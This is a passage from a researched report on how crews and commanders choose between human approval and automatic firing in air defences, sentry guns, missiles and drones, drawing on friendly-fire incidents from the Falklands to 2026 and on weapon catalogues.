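In the Falklands War of 1982, British crews had the opposite problem, as automation shut down when they needed it. Sea Wolf, a short-range missile carried by two British frigates, normally followed its target automatically by radar, but an operator could instead track low-flying aircraft through a television camera. On 25 May, two Argentine jets flew close together toward HMS *Broadsword*. By most accounts, the tracking system could not separate them and shut down before the crew could fire. The crew had it working again when a second pair attacked, but the destroyer *Coventry* turned across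 *Broadsword*'s line of fire. Bombs sank *Coventry*, and 19 of its crew died.

A human fallback is of limited use at such short notice. An operator who takes over from a failed tracker has to find the aircraft, follow it and fire in the seconds that remain. The designers had automated this work because people were too slow at it. The capacity calculation assumes that automatic mode removes the crew's working time, but on *Broadsword* that time became a factor again when little time remained.

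### The Red Sea since 2023

Late in 2023, the Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea with missiles and drones. The American warships sent to protect them were under threat for weeks at a time. Galluch's habit of sailing for months with no doctrine active suits a ship that can expect some notice before a fight, which ships in the Red Sea often could not. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes continuous threats to one carrier group from ballistic missiles, anti-ship missiles and one-way attack drones. The carrier's own jets were taking off and landing in the same airspace, and the theory gives no clear answer when threats and friendly traffic are both dense.

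In January 2024, the destroyer *Gravely* shot down a Houthi cruise missile with its Phalanx gun about a mile from the ship. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers a mile in just over five seconds. If a sailor approved the burst, that sailor was at the console and ready before the missile came into range. The gun could equally have been in automatic mode, but it was not in stand-by with nobody at the controls, as *Stark*'s was in 1987.

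Eleven months later, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, and narrowly missed a second. No one was killed or seriously injured. The Houthis had fired drones and cruise missiles at the group that night. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for another cruise missile. The pilot assumed that the missile rising from the cruiser was aimed at a Houthi weapon until the missile changed course toward the jet.

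Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of mistakes that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire situation, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it. It is unclear which Aegis doctrine was active. According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, the investigators criticised the captain's decision to fire as neither reasonable nor prudent. If that second-hand account is accurate, a person decided to fire, as on *Vincennes*.

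A jet that the system had misidentified as a cruise missile would have been in at least as much danger under Auto-Special doctrine against cruise missiles. Requiring a person's approval gave that person a chance to catch the mistake, but they were relying on the same false identification. A protected corridor for returning jets, like the Defense Science Board had recommended for Patriot after 2003, might have reduced the danger more. It would have had to be narrow, or the Houthis' missiles could have come through it too.

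The Navy's explanation is mostly about people. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blames too little training between *Gettysburg* and the rest of the group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which means that crew members who doubt a decision do not press the point hard enough. On *Vincennes*, an officer spoke up and got a raised hand in reply. An approval step protects friendly aircraft only if such doubts reach the person giving the approval and make him pause.

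Janes reports that the shoot-down came about a week after the group entered the Red Sea, immediately after its first strike against Houthi positions. The AP reports that regular missile attacks put the carrier's crew under stress. Such a crew has a reason to prefer fast settings and quick decisions when it has had little practice at recognising its own aircraft in a raid.

### Low settings, sudden need, little time?

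*Stark* and *Hanit* both kept their defences low while things were calm, and both were attacked suddenly. The crew of *Stark*, however, had some time to raise its defences. The Mirage was 43 nautical miles away at 21:03 and 32.5 at 21:05, so it crossed the 39-mile mark, where the crew of *Coontz* had acted, at about 21:04. *Stark* then had roughly five minutes, but for most of that time its officers did not believe that they were under attack.

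A button that changes the mode faster would do little to help such ships. A standing order would be better, for instance to man the gun and set it to automatic whenever an aircraft on an attack profile comes within 40 miles. A tactical action officer could follow it without first concluding that a friendly country's pilot meant to attack. But with 330 Iraqi missions in nine months, crews would have had many false alarms, and some might have started to ignore the order.

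*Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* do not fit the pattern. Both crews were alert, armed and expecting an attack, and both misidentified an aircraft. *Jarrett*'s gun was in automatic when a lower setting would have kept it from hitting *Missouri*. Sudden need was a problem for some ships, but these few cases give no reason to think that a higher usual setting would have been safer overall. The cases are also unrepresentative. The precautions on *Coontz* drew attention mainly because another ship failed to take them three days later, and other crews must have changed their settings many times without anyone writing about it.

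After *Stark*, commanders made it clearer that captains could fire first. After *Vincennes*, General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, ordered a correction to the guidance that had labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy. These are the two best-documented cases, and neither shows commanders responding to an accident by ordering a different mode.

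## Rocket defences, sentry guns, guided missiles and drones

An Iron Dome crew has at most 15 seconds to decide whether to fire at a rocket, while the officers on *Stark* had several minutes. Officers who operate Iron Dome still describe giving the order themselves, which suggests that time pressure alone does not determine how much crews leave to the machine. Sentry guns and air-launched missiles allow more time, and their buyers and commanders mostly wanted a person's approval as well, because they doubted the machine would recognise the right target. Drone pilots in Ukraine often hand over the last part of an attack to the machine because jamming is about to cut their radio link.

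### Fifteen seconds at Eilat

Israel has used Iron Dome against short-range rockets since 2011. A radar tracks each rocket, a computer predicts where it will land, and the battery normally does not fire at those heading for open ground. According to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, the software compares more than 800 possible intercepts per target within a few seconds, allowing for no-fire zones and friendly aircraft, and then recommends the best one to the operator. If the battery fires only after the operator approves, it is in semi-automatic mode.

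Tal Mimran, who manages an international law forum at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, told AFCEA, an American association for military communications, that Iron Dome is "the closest system you have to real automation". Lieutenant Dima Kisilov, who commanded an Iron Dome shift near Eilat, says in *Trigger fingers*, a 2017 set of Ynetnews interviews, that "there's no such thing as auto-pilot". Both can be right, because the machine does nearly all the work of an engagement and the officer decides whether to use the result.

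Kisilov was on duty late one evening in February 2017 when, with no particular warning, four rockets came out of the Sinai Peninsula toward Eilat. He had to judge whether they were rockets, since the radar also picks up birds and clouds, and whether they were aimed at Israel or were part of the fighting inside Sinai. His technician had slightly different data on another screen, so he asked what the technician was seeing and then ordered the interception, all in 14 seconds.

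Under the capacity formula, a crew that has 15 seconds and needs 14 for each engagement can handle one rocket. Kisilov handled four because he recognised them as a barrage and made one decision about all of them. The formula should therefore count decisions rather than missiles whenever a crew can approve targets as a group. Group approval lets a crew stay in semi-automatic mode against a much larger attack, but the crew would not separately check a friendly aircraft that the computer had wrongly included in the group.

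An operator named Elisha told Israel Today that when many rockets arrive at once, the crew must choose "in a flash" which ones to shoot down, because interceptors wasted on stray rockets will not be available for those heading for towns. The outlet reports that a soldier always makes the final decision.

The other two officers in the Ynetnews interviews operated different systems. Lieutenant Ron Shavit shot down a drone from Gaza with a Patriot in July 2014. He says an officer has 10 to 45 seconds to make such a decision, and he used some of that time to get permission by radio from the commander of the air force. Second Lieutenant Chen Shaked fired an Arrow interceptor at a missile from Syria in March 2017, six weeks after arriving at the battery. He did not ask permission, because the missile could have hit before an answer came. Time pressure moved the second decision down the chain of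 command to a 20-year-old, but in both cases a person still decided to fire.

The army had good reason to present these three officers, since each had made a successful interception. They are still direct witnesses, and their accounts agree on who gave the order. But their accounts can't show how often crews approved a recommendation without really judging it.

### The launches of March 2018

On the night of 25 March 2018, Iron Dome fired interceptors at machine-gun bullets from a Hamas live-fire exercise in Gaza. The system had classified some of the gunfire as rockets heading for the community of Zikim. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, reports that it fired 10 interceptors, while Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reports about 20. At roughly $50,000 each, they cost between $500,000 and $1 million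 in total.

Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who led Israel's air defences, told reporters that the crew had five seconds to decide and that the battery commander was right to intercept. Neither account includes the engagement mode, but the commander was probably in the loop, having decided to intercept. If so, the approval must have covered many launches at once, because nobody could have examined 10 or 20 targets separately in five seconds.

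Haimovich blamed "over-sensitivity". The military had made the system more sensitive because it expected demonstrations along the Gaza border in the following weeks. This change to the target criteria came well before the gunfire began and probably mattered more than the approval. Haimovich says the false target behaved like a ballistic missile in every way, and the commander had almost no time to look for evidence against that.

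Zitun's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'* reports that Haimovich denied any human or technical error and that an air force inquiry agreed. The Jewish Press quotes Haimovich as saying that the system "was and is over-sensitive", which matches the military's assessment. The expected-cost rule supports this sensitive setting up to a point. A wasted interceptor does far less harm than a rocket hitting a town, so the military could accept many false alarms to stop one hit. The setting would be much harder to defend if the mistaken shots were likely to hit aircraft.

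The launches also set off sirens that sent thousands of people to shelters, and residents who hear enough false alarms may stop going to shelters. Israeli tanks shelled two Hamas positions that night. Gross suggests that the army may have done so because it mistakenly believed the exercise was aimed at Israel. A false track can therefore lead to an attack on people even when the defensive weapon hits nothing.

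### C-RAM and Trophy

The American C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) gun is a land version of Phalanx. The US Army took it to Iraq in 2005 to protect bases from mortar bombs and rockets. Most accounts describe a semi-automatic system that detects the projectile, sounds the alarm and aims, but leaves a soldier to approve the burst after checking that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The check takes a few seconds, but is worthwhile on a base that helicopters use regularly.

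The public record does not show how strictly crews followed the procedure. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023, recommends that Britain release more about how people and machines share the work, and suggests an American presentation on C-RAM to United Nations experts as a possible model. A government's description of its own procedure is useful, but it is better evidence of what crews are supposed to do than of what they actually do.

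Trophy, an Israeli system that protects tanks and other armoured vehicles, has to fire too quickly for a soldier to approve each shot. Its radar detects an incoming anti-tank rocket or missile, and a launcher on the vehicle fires a burst of metal pellets at it. A rocket fired from 150 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in half a second. A soldier would need much of that time just to see a light and press a button, even with no decision to make.

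A Trophy crew therefore chooses between on and off. Switching the system off removes the risk that it will injure soldiers walking beside the tank, but leaves the tank without its protection. Rafael, the manufacturer, says the danger to nearby troops is small. It is unclear how often crews have switched Trophy off for this reason. Crews routinely let Trophy fire automatically, but this is weak evidence that they like automation, because the system would be useless if a person had to approve each shot. The choice is also easier because hardly any friendly object flies at a tank as fast as a rocket.

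### Who shot down the American jets over Kuwait?

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 brought missiles, drones and crewed aircraft into the same airspace. Shortly after 7 a.m. Kuwaiti time on 2 March, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. The best available evidence suggests that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter shot down all three, probably with heat-seeking missiles that its pilot launched by pressing a trigger. No published official finding confirms which weapon was used or explains the mistake.

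CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, issued a statement the same day, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). It attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and announced an investigation. A country's air defences include its fighters, though many readers would take the phrase to mean missile batteries on the ground.

Suspicion fell on the Patriot system, which Kuwait operates and which shot down friendly jets in 2003. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a "general consensus" that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible and used the case to warn about errors in automated weapons. The magazine had no finding that a Patriot had fired, let alone automatically.

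By then a different account was already public. According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), three people familiar with the initial reports had told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot launched three missiles. CENTCOM declined to comment. Air & Space Forces Magazine had similar information from its own sources, but both outlets may have relied on the same early reports.

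Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, describes video that supports this account. The footage, which appears genuine but is unconfirmed, shows an F/A-18 and a burning F-15E close together. The short distance and the damage to the rear of the F-15E suggest a heat-seeking Sidewinder missile. Sidewinders emit no radar signal, so the F-15E crews may not have known they were under attack.

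A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that, to fire, a pilot selects the missile, the radar locks on to an aircraft almost immediately, and a cue appears when the target is in range. The pilot then presses the trigger to launch the missile, which guides itself. If the missiles were fired this way, a person was in the loop for every shot. The former pilot could imagine one accidental launch but not three. He speculated that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, but found even this explanation hard to believe.

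Later publications differ more in how confidently they say what happened than in the evidence they give. In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down the jets. The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists them only as losses to friendly fire over Kuwait. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, calls the F/A-18 account uncorroborated. He also reports an interview on Iranian state television in which three pilots took credit for the confusion, saying they had flown two F-5 fighters to Kuwait at less than 50 feet and bombed an American camp there. CENTCOM did mention attacks by Iranian aircraft, but the pilots' account of why the Kuwaiti fired is a claim by one side in the war.

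A similar loss followed on 4 December, when an American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. In a preliminary assessment, CENTCOM attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after a series of Iranian drone and missile attacks (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). An American official confirmed to the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The investigation continues, and it is not publicly known which weapon was used or whether any automated function was involved.

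The Pentagon also announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", so anyone who later searches its records for these incidents will need to use both terms.

These losses are evidence about mistaken identity in crowded airspace. They are not evidence that automatic firing caused the Gulf's worst friendly-fire incident of the war, and they don't show which modes the region's Patriot crews were using against Iranian missiles.

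### Brimstone

Britain's Brimstone is an anti-tank missile that aircraft launch from several kilometres away. With the original "fire and forget" version, the crew chose an area, and after launch the missile searched it with a small radar and attacked a vehicle that matched its stored description of a target. The Royal Air Force had wanted it to use against columns of Soviet tanks, where a pilot might have time for only one pass and almost every vehicle in the area would be hostile.

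In Afghanistan, an enemy pickup truck could be parked next to a civilian one, and radar cannot identify who is inside. British rules of engagement required a person to identify the specific target and keep control of the attack, so the Royal Air Force could not use the original Brimstone missile there. In 2008 the Ministry of Defence ordered an urgent modification that added laser guidance. With the modified missile, called Dual Mode Brimstone, a person holds a laser spot on the chosen vehicle and the missile follows it. If a child walks into view, the person can move the spot away.

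In Afghanistan, a crew circling over a suspected fighter could often watch for many minutes before firing, so lack of time was not the problem. The rules required a person to make the final choice of vehicle, which the modified missile allowed and the self-guiding one did not.

In September 2011, during the intervention in Libya, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets fired more than twenty of the original, self-guiding missiles at a column of military vehicles in the desert near Sebha, and reportedly destroyed seven or eight. The crews had chosen the column, and the missiles selected which vehicle each would hit.

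This was acceptable in the desert because there was little else nearby that the missiles could mistake for a target. It was also attractive against a column of that size, because a laser spot has to stay on one vehicle until the missile arrives. A crew guiding each missile by hand would have needed many separate attacks, and the surviving drivers would have scattered. The same air force chose opposite settings for the same family of missiles, and the target's surroundings explain the change better than any new trust in the radar.

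### South Korean sentry guns

A sentry gun monitors a border or fence with cameras and can aim at a person who approaches. South Korea tested one, the SGR-A1, along the demilitarised zone with North Korea. According to some reports, it had an automatic firing mode, but in 2010 a spokesman for its manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, told the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that it could not fire automatically at what it detected. The accounts may differ because they refer to different versions of the gun, or because the manufacturer had disabled the function.

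There is better evidence about the Super aEgis II, a larger gun from another South Korean company, DoDAAM. When Simon Parkin visited the company for the BBC in 2015, an engineer told him that the original version could fire by itself, but that every customer had asked for safeguards because they feared it would make a mistake. DoDAAM changed the design so that an operator now has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then approve the shot. The password lock is a fire inhibit, and the need for approval puts the gun in semi-automatic mode. Buyers included air bases in the United Arab Emirates.

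This account comes from the manufacturer, which has an interest in describing its customers as careful. But the company also had an interest in advertising the automatic function, and it told the BBC that buyers did not want that function. A contract or a statement from a buyer would strengthen the account.

The customers gave up very little, because a delay of a few seconds rarely matters when the gun detects someone far away. DoDAAM said it could find a person in the dark from 2.2 kilometres. Walking that distance at five kilometres an hour takes about 26 minutes, so a guard has time to look at the picture, issue a warning over the loudspeaker and call a superior. The person might be a soldier from the base, a lost farmer or, in Korea, a defector, and a mistaken shot can kill someone who was no threat.

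### When Ukrainian drone pilots hand over

Most small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera, and the pilot steers by its picture until the drone hits. The radio link often fails near the end of the flight. Jammers on vehicles and in trenches are strongest at close range, and a drone that descends behind trees or a hill loses contact even without jamming. The pilot may fly toward a target for ten minutes and lose the picture in the last few seconds.

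Terminal guidance partly makes up for a lost link between pilot and drone. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software on the drone follows that patch of the image and steers toward it without the link. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, advertises a module that takes over for roughly the last 500 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 18 seconds.

Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in March 2025 that such autonomy raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Units could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These are estimates for a fast-changing war. Manufacturers promise similar gains, but they have a commercial interest in doing so. Even a much smaller improvement would explain why pilots use the software where jamming is heavy.

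A simple comparison shows when handing over pays. Let h be the chance that a pilot with a working link hits the target, q the chance that the link fails during the final approach, and g the chance that the software hits once it has locked on. If a drone that loses its link always misses, the pilot should hand over when

g > (1 − q)h

Suppose the pilot hits 80% of the time with a working link and the software hits 60% of the time. Handing control to the software is then better if the chance of losing the link is above 25%. If jamming cuts the link on half of all final approaches, the pilot's overall hit rate falls to 40%, below the software's 60%.

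By the same calculation, manual control is better when there is little jamming, or when the drone trails a fibre-optic cable, as many on both sides did by 2025. Jammers can't interrupt the signal in the cable, although the cable can snag or break. A pilot with a reliable picture can aim for an open hatch or the entrance of a dugout, follow a soldier behind a tree, or turn away if the vehicle proves to be friendly. Image-following software has more trouble with targets that are small, disappear behind something or look like their surroundings.

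A pilot who hands control to the software must also choose when to do so. At long range the target is only a few pixels across, and the software may start tracking a nearby object instead. If the pilot waits too long, the link may fail before the software locks on. The natural choice is to lock on shortly before the jamming becomes severe, but the pilot has to guess where that will happen.

### Locking on is different from picking

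With terminal guidance, the pilot detects, classifies and identifies a target, such as a tank, decides to strike it and marks it. The drone then carries out the attack. The pilot gives up the chance to abort, but in heavy jamming the pilot was about to lose that chance anyway. Terminal guidance therefore removes less human control than the phrase "autonomous drone" implies.

Reports often fail to distinguish drones that search an area and choose their own targets from drones that only complete an attack on a target the pilot chose. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites reports from 2023 and 2024 that Ukraine uses loitering munitions, drones that circle until they attack, which strike "without human approval in the terminal stage of operation". That could describe a munition whose pilot picked the target and then lost the link, or one that found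 the target alone. Bode notes that people usually approve attacks by such munitions.

The evidence for drones that pick their own targets comes largely from manufacturers and disputed reports. In 2023 the company behind a Ukrainian drone called Saker Scout told the journalist David Hambling that the drone had carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale. Bondar's 2025 study describes Ukraine's systems as partly autonomous, with people still responsible for the decision to strike. Some units may have used more autonomy than she could observe, but a company's claim of a few uses does not show that the practice is normal.

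According to Watts, a UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator. The manufacturer disputes this. Even if the panel was right about the missing connection, the munitions may not have chosen the targets, because an operator could have selected them before the link went down.

Manufacturers' claims about human control need the same care. AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade 300, says operators have to approve each strike and can wave the munition off if a civilian appears. This is the company's account of how people use the weapon, not of what the weapon could do without them. Watts also quotes company officials who claim that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

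### Time, radio link or target?

These weapons allow some comparisons in which one factor changes while much else stays the same.

| Weapon and situation | Time for a decision | Risk of losing the link | Target | Reported setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trophy | Under a second | None | Anti-tank rocket or missile | Automatic while switched on |
| Iron Dome | 5 to 15 seconds | Low | Rocket | A person approves |
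| Brimstone, Afghanistan | Often minutes | Low | Vehicle near civilians | A person guides the missile |
| Brimstone, Libya, 2011 | Limited by the size of the column | Low | Military column in the desert | The missile picks the vehicle |
| Super aEgis II | Minutes | Low | A person | A person approves |
| Radio-controlled drone under jamming | Seconds | High | One the pilot has picked | The machine flies the last stretch |
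| Fibre-optic drone | Seconds | Low | One the pilot has picked | Manual |

Time pressure clearly explains why Trophy fires automatically, but it explains the other cases much less well. The Israeli officers had only fifteen seconds, but they used them, and the military gave them simple orders and let them approve rockets in groups. Time pressure seems to force automatic fire only when people can't react at all, or when there are too many targets to handle one by one, as in the desert near Sebha.

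The kind of target best explains whether a person or the machine chooses what to attack. Users let the machine choose when almost anything that matched its criteria would be hostile, such as a rocket about to hit a tank or a vehicle in a desert column. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, fits this pattern because it looks for enemy radars, which few civilians operate. When the target was a person, or a truck that might belong to anyone, buyers and commanders insisted on human approval, even though the machine could have fired without it.

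The risk of losing the radio link best explains why operators hand control to the drone on its final approach. Fibre-optic drones are the most useful comparison, because the pilot, target and speed can all be the same, but the cable avoids jamming and so largely removes the reason to hand over. However, the evidence for this comparison comes from scattered accounts, and nobody has published a count of attacks made with target lock and attacks flown manually by the same units.

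Jamming could still push pilots from choosing the target themselves to letting the drone choose it. Terminal guidance works only if the pilot can see and mark the target before the link fails. If jammers cut the link several kilometres out, the pilot has no target to mark. The unit must then control the drone by cable, attack a fixed point that it already knows, give up the mission or send a drone that searches by itself. With the last option, jamming would lead the unit to let the drone choose the target, regardless of how well the drone can tell a soldier from a farmer.

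## How often settings moved toward autonomy

Nobody has published figures on whether settings moved more often toward autonomy or toward human control. Researchers have counted what weapons can do, and accident reports, memoirs and interviews document about eleven changes in how people used them. Jamming led Ukrainian drone pilots to let software control the end of an attack, while buyers of a South Korean sentry gun insisted on approving every shot.

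### Two catalogues of capability

The largest public dataset comes from *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They listed 381 weapon systems and unarmed military robots with some autonomous function, in service or under development in twelve countries. For each one they recorded its type, purpose, users, state of development and what it could do by itself. They do not claim the list is complete, and they left out guided missiles because there are so many.

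They found that 154 of the 381 systems automate at least part of targeting.

| What the system can do | Systems |
|---|---|
| Find and rank targets for a person, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Help a person choose targets, but it is unclear whether it can also attack alone | 31 |
| Attack without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
| Pass on target information (unarmed, or not known to be armed) | 24 |

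The 49 systems that can fire by themselves make up a third of the total, but that figure doesn't measure how often they do so. Most of the 49 protect ships, bases or vehicles and have more than one engagement mode. A gun that spends ten minutes a year in automatic mode counts the same as one that a crew leaves in that mode for a whole deployment.

SIPRI says little about how crews use the settings and notes that information is too scarce for detailed comparisons. It assumes that short-range guns such as Phalanx normally run in automatic mode because they are the last line of defence. *Stark*'s captain described the opposite practice. In 2014 a British minister told Parliament that for Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release", as quoted by Bode and Watts. This could mean approving each burst or only switching the gun to automatic, so the answer doesn't establish which mode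 British crews used.

SIPRI reports that Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic setting for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. This fits what Captain Galluch told Scharre, but SIPRI's source is a 2005 conference paper on simulation models, which is weak evidence of what crews did at sea.

Bode and Watts cover fewer systems in more depth. Their 28 entries include eleven short-range defences, eleven that protect a wider area and six against ballistic missiles. They sought systems from the leading developers of autonomous weapons and deliberately included three types that had shot down airliners, so the catalogue is not a random sample. Each entry describes the system's upgrades and, where possible, how quickly it can fire in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators of human control. Russia's S-400, for example, reportedly needs nine or ten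 seconds and can engage up to 36 targets.

A short response time shows how little chance a crew would have to object in automatic mode, but not how often the crew selects that mode. Bode and Watts mention in a footnote that it also matters how long a system runs with its operator only supervising. The catalogue does not record this, presumably because no public source reports it.

Newer surveys also describe what weapons can do without recording how often crews change their modes. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) finds more companies in more countries adding autonomous functions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and the Harpy among weapons that can select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions.

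The entry for a weapon's capability can also change while the weapon stays the same. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, reports that the Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2 drone advertised it as having "both autonomous and manual modes". After the UN panel's report on Libya, the company said that the operator fully performed the drone's missions. A researcher who relied on the company's descriptions would have coded the drone differently before and after the UN report.

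### Has a minimal human role become normal?

Bode and Watts use their catalogue and five shoot-downs to argue that human control over air defences has become "meaningless". They mean that operators often cannot deliberate about a particular target, and that operators' part in the decision has shrunk over the decades.

On this account, the shift toward autonomy was gradual. Engineers responded to faster and more numerous threats with a series of software updates, each of which automated a little more of the work. Operators went from running engagements to monitoring them. They now have to step in only when something unusual happens, with less practice than their predecessors had and perhaps a few seconds to understand what the computer is doing. A required approval then becomes a brief chance to veto, because operators will go along with the computer unless they find a reason to refuse in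 time.

When this goes wrong, governments tend to blame the operator. Iran, for example, attributed the loss of a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020 to "human error". The division of work between crew and machine then goes unexamined, and other states keep buying and upgrading similar systems. Bode and Watts conclude that a minimal human role has become an unspoken norm, which could weaken any standard of human control that governments negotiate at the United Nations. Bode has since extended the argument to drones that circle before attacking and to software that helps choose targets.

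An American law gives the argument some support. Since 1987, according to Bode and Watts, it has barred missile defences such as Patriot from using lethal force without an "affirmative human decision", but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley thinks the Army could satisfy it with little more than "a warm body" at the console. If so, the human role could shrink a great deal without anyone breaking or amending the law.

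The best reply is that crews and commanders often act as if they reject the norm. Galluch was comfortable spending months at sea with no weapons doctrine active. Patriot units went back to having operators make the decisions during the 1991 war, and in 2003 the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire. Some upgrades also help people judge targets. The French Crotale, one of the 28 systems, gained an infrared camera that lets an operator see whether a radar dot is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

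Bode and Watts could answer that their claim is about the moment of engagement, so months of manual control with no targets are irrelevant. A captain who keeps Auto-Special off until a raid and then switches it on fits both views. Bode and Watts also know about the restrictions of 2003, but regard such measures as tactical changes that did not alter the underlying trend. This understates the importance of the Air Force's order, which removed much of Patriot's ability to stop ballistic missiles in order to add a human decision.

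The claim about vetoes is convincing for a six-second gun in automatic mode and for crews that have learned to trust the computer. It is less convincing for Iron Dome, whose officers describe using their few seconds to consult a colleague. The catalogue doesn't contain the evidence needed to show a long decline in how much people decide. Its upgrades show only that machines do more. Evidence of a decline would be that today's crews reject fewer bad recommendations than crews did in 1985, or spend less time on each.

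### Eleven changes of setting

The table lists the cases for which the public record describes a usual setting, a change or both. A change is "toward the machine" if people gave up a step they would otherwise have performed in an attack, and "toward people" if they took one back or added one. New orders and fire inhibits therefore count as changes, as do switches of mode.

| Case | Usual setting | What prompted a change | Direction | Reversed? | Evidence |
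|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot, first Scud attacks, 1991 | Guidance against automatic | Ballistic missiles | Toward the machine | By some units, within about a week | Good: official review and an insider |
| US Patriot, later in January 1991 | Automatic | Launches at false targets | Toward people | Yes, by 2003 | Good, but number of units unknown |
| Israeli Patriot, 1991 | Automatic | Apparently, doubts about its results | Toward people | Unknown | Weak: a journalist's recollection |
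| US Patriot, 1992–2003 | Unclear just after the war | Trust in the 1991 results; missile threat | Toward the machine | Partly, after 2003 | Fair: mostly one insider |
| US Patriot, after the Tornado, 2003 | Automatic | Loss of an allied jet | Toward people | Yes, by mistake | Fair: one insider |
| US Patriot, after the F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic, launchers on standby | Loss of a second jet | Toward people | No; similar limits in 2017 | Fair: mostly one insider |
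| Aegis ships | Manual | An expected fight | Toward the machine | Yes, routinely | Weak: one captain's account |
| Brimstone, Afghanistan, 2008 | Missile picks the vehicle | Civilians near targets | Toward people | In Libya, at least once | Good: official order |
| Brimstone, Libya, 2011 | A person guides the missile | Large column in the desert | Toward the machine | Unknown | Fair: reports of one attack |
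| Super aEgis II sentry gun | Automatic, as designed | Buyers' fear of mistakes | Toward people | Not by 2015 | Weak: manufacturer's word |
| Radio-controlled drones, Ukraine | Pilot flies to impact | Jamming | Toward the machine | Where pilots use fibre-optic cable | Weak: estimates and makers' claims |
| *Stark*, 1987 | Gun in manual; stand-by that evening | Nothing in time | None during the attack | – | Good: official inquiry |
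| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Crew fires the missiles | – | None known | – | Good, but partly blacked out |
| *Jarrett*, 1991 | Unknown; gun in automatic that day | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fair: official summary |
| *Hanit*, 2006 | Defences not activated | – | None | – | Fair: press reports |
| Iron Dome | A person approves | – | None known | – | Fair: officers' interviews |
| C-RAM | A person approves | – | None known | – | Weak: describes procedure |
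| Trophy | Automatic while on | – | None known | – | Fair: follows from the design |

Of the eleven changes, five moved toward autonomy and six toward human control. The difference is not meaningful, because it depends on how the changes are counted. If the two restrictions of 2003 are counted as a single response to friendly fire, there are five changes in each direction. If the Aegis row is excluded because it describes a captain's habit rather than a recorded event, there are four toward autonomy and six toward human control.

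The reasons for the changes are more informative than the totals. People gave the machine more to do when they faced fast missiles, a large column, jamming or an expected fight. They took work back after false targets or the loss of a friendly aircraft, or when they feared hitting the wrong thing. The Israeli case is a partial exception, since the doubts there seem to have been about whether Patriot hit anything at all. The overall pattern is close to what the expected-cost rule predicts, though the rule could also have produced very different totals in a different set of wars.

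Of the five shifts toward autonomy, only the change in Patriot's usual setting between the wars, which Hawley describes, clearly counts as drift. Crews made the other four for a raid, an attack or the end of one flight, although Ukrainian units may by now routinely hand over control.

SIPRI reports that the sentry gun's manufacturer kept two automatic modes when it added one that requires approval, and that every user chose the approval mode. This makes the sentry-gun case better evidence of a choice than it first appears, because the buyers had the automatic function and left it off. But SIPRI relies on the same BBC article as other accounts, so the evidence still rests on the manufacturer's word.

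Designers sometimes make the choice in advance. According to SIPRI, Trophy reportedly shuts down if the crewless vehicle carrying it loses contact with its operator. In Ukraine, by contrast, the machine is allowed to carry on because the link might break. One difference is that the Ukrainian pilot has already picked the target.

### Why the tally is not a rate

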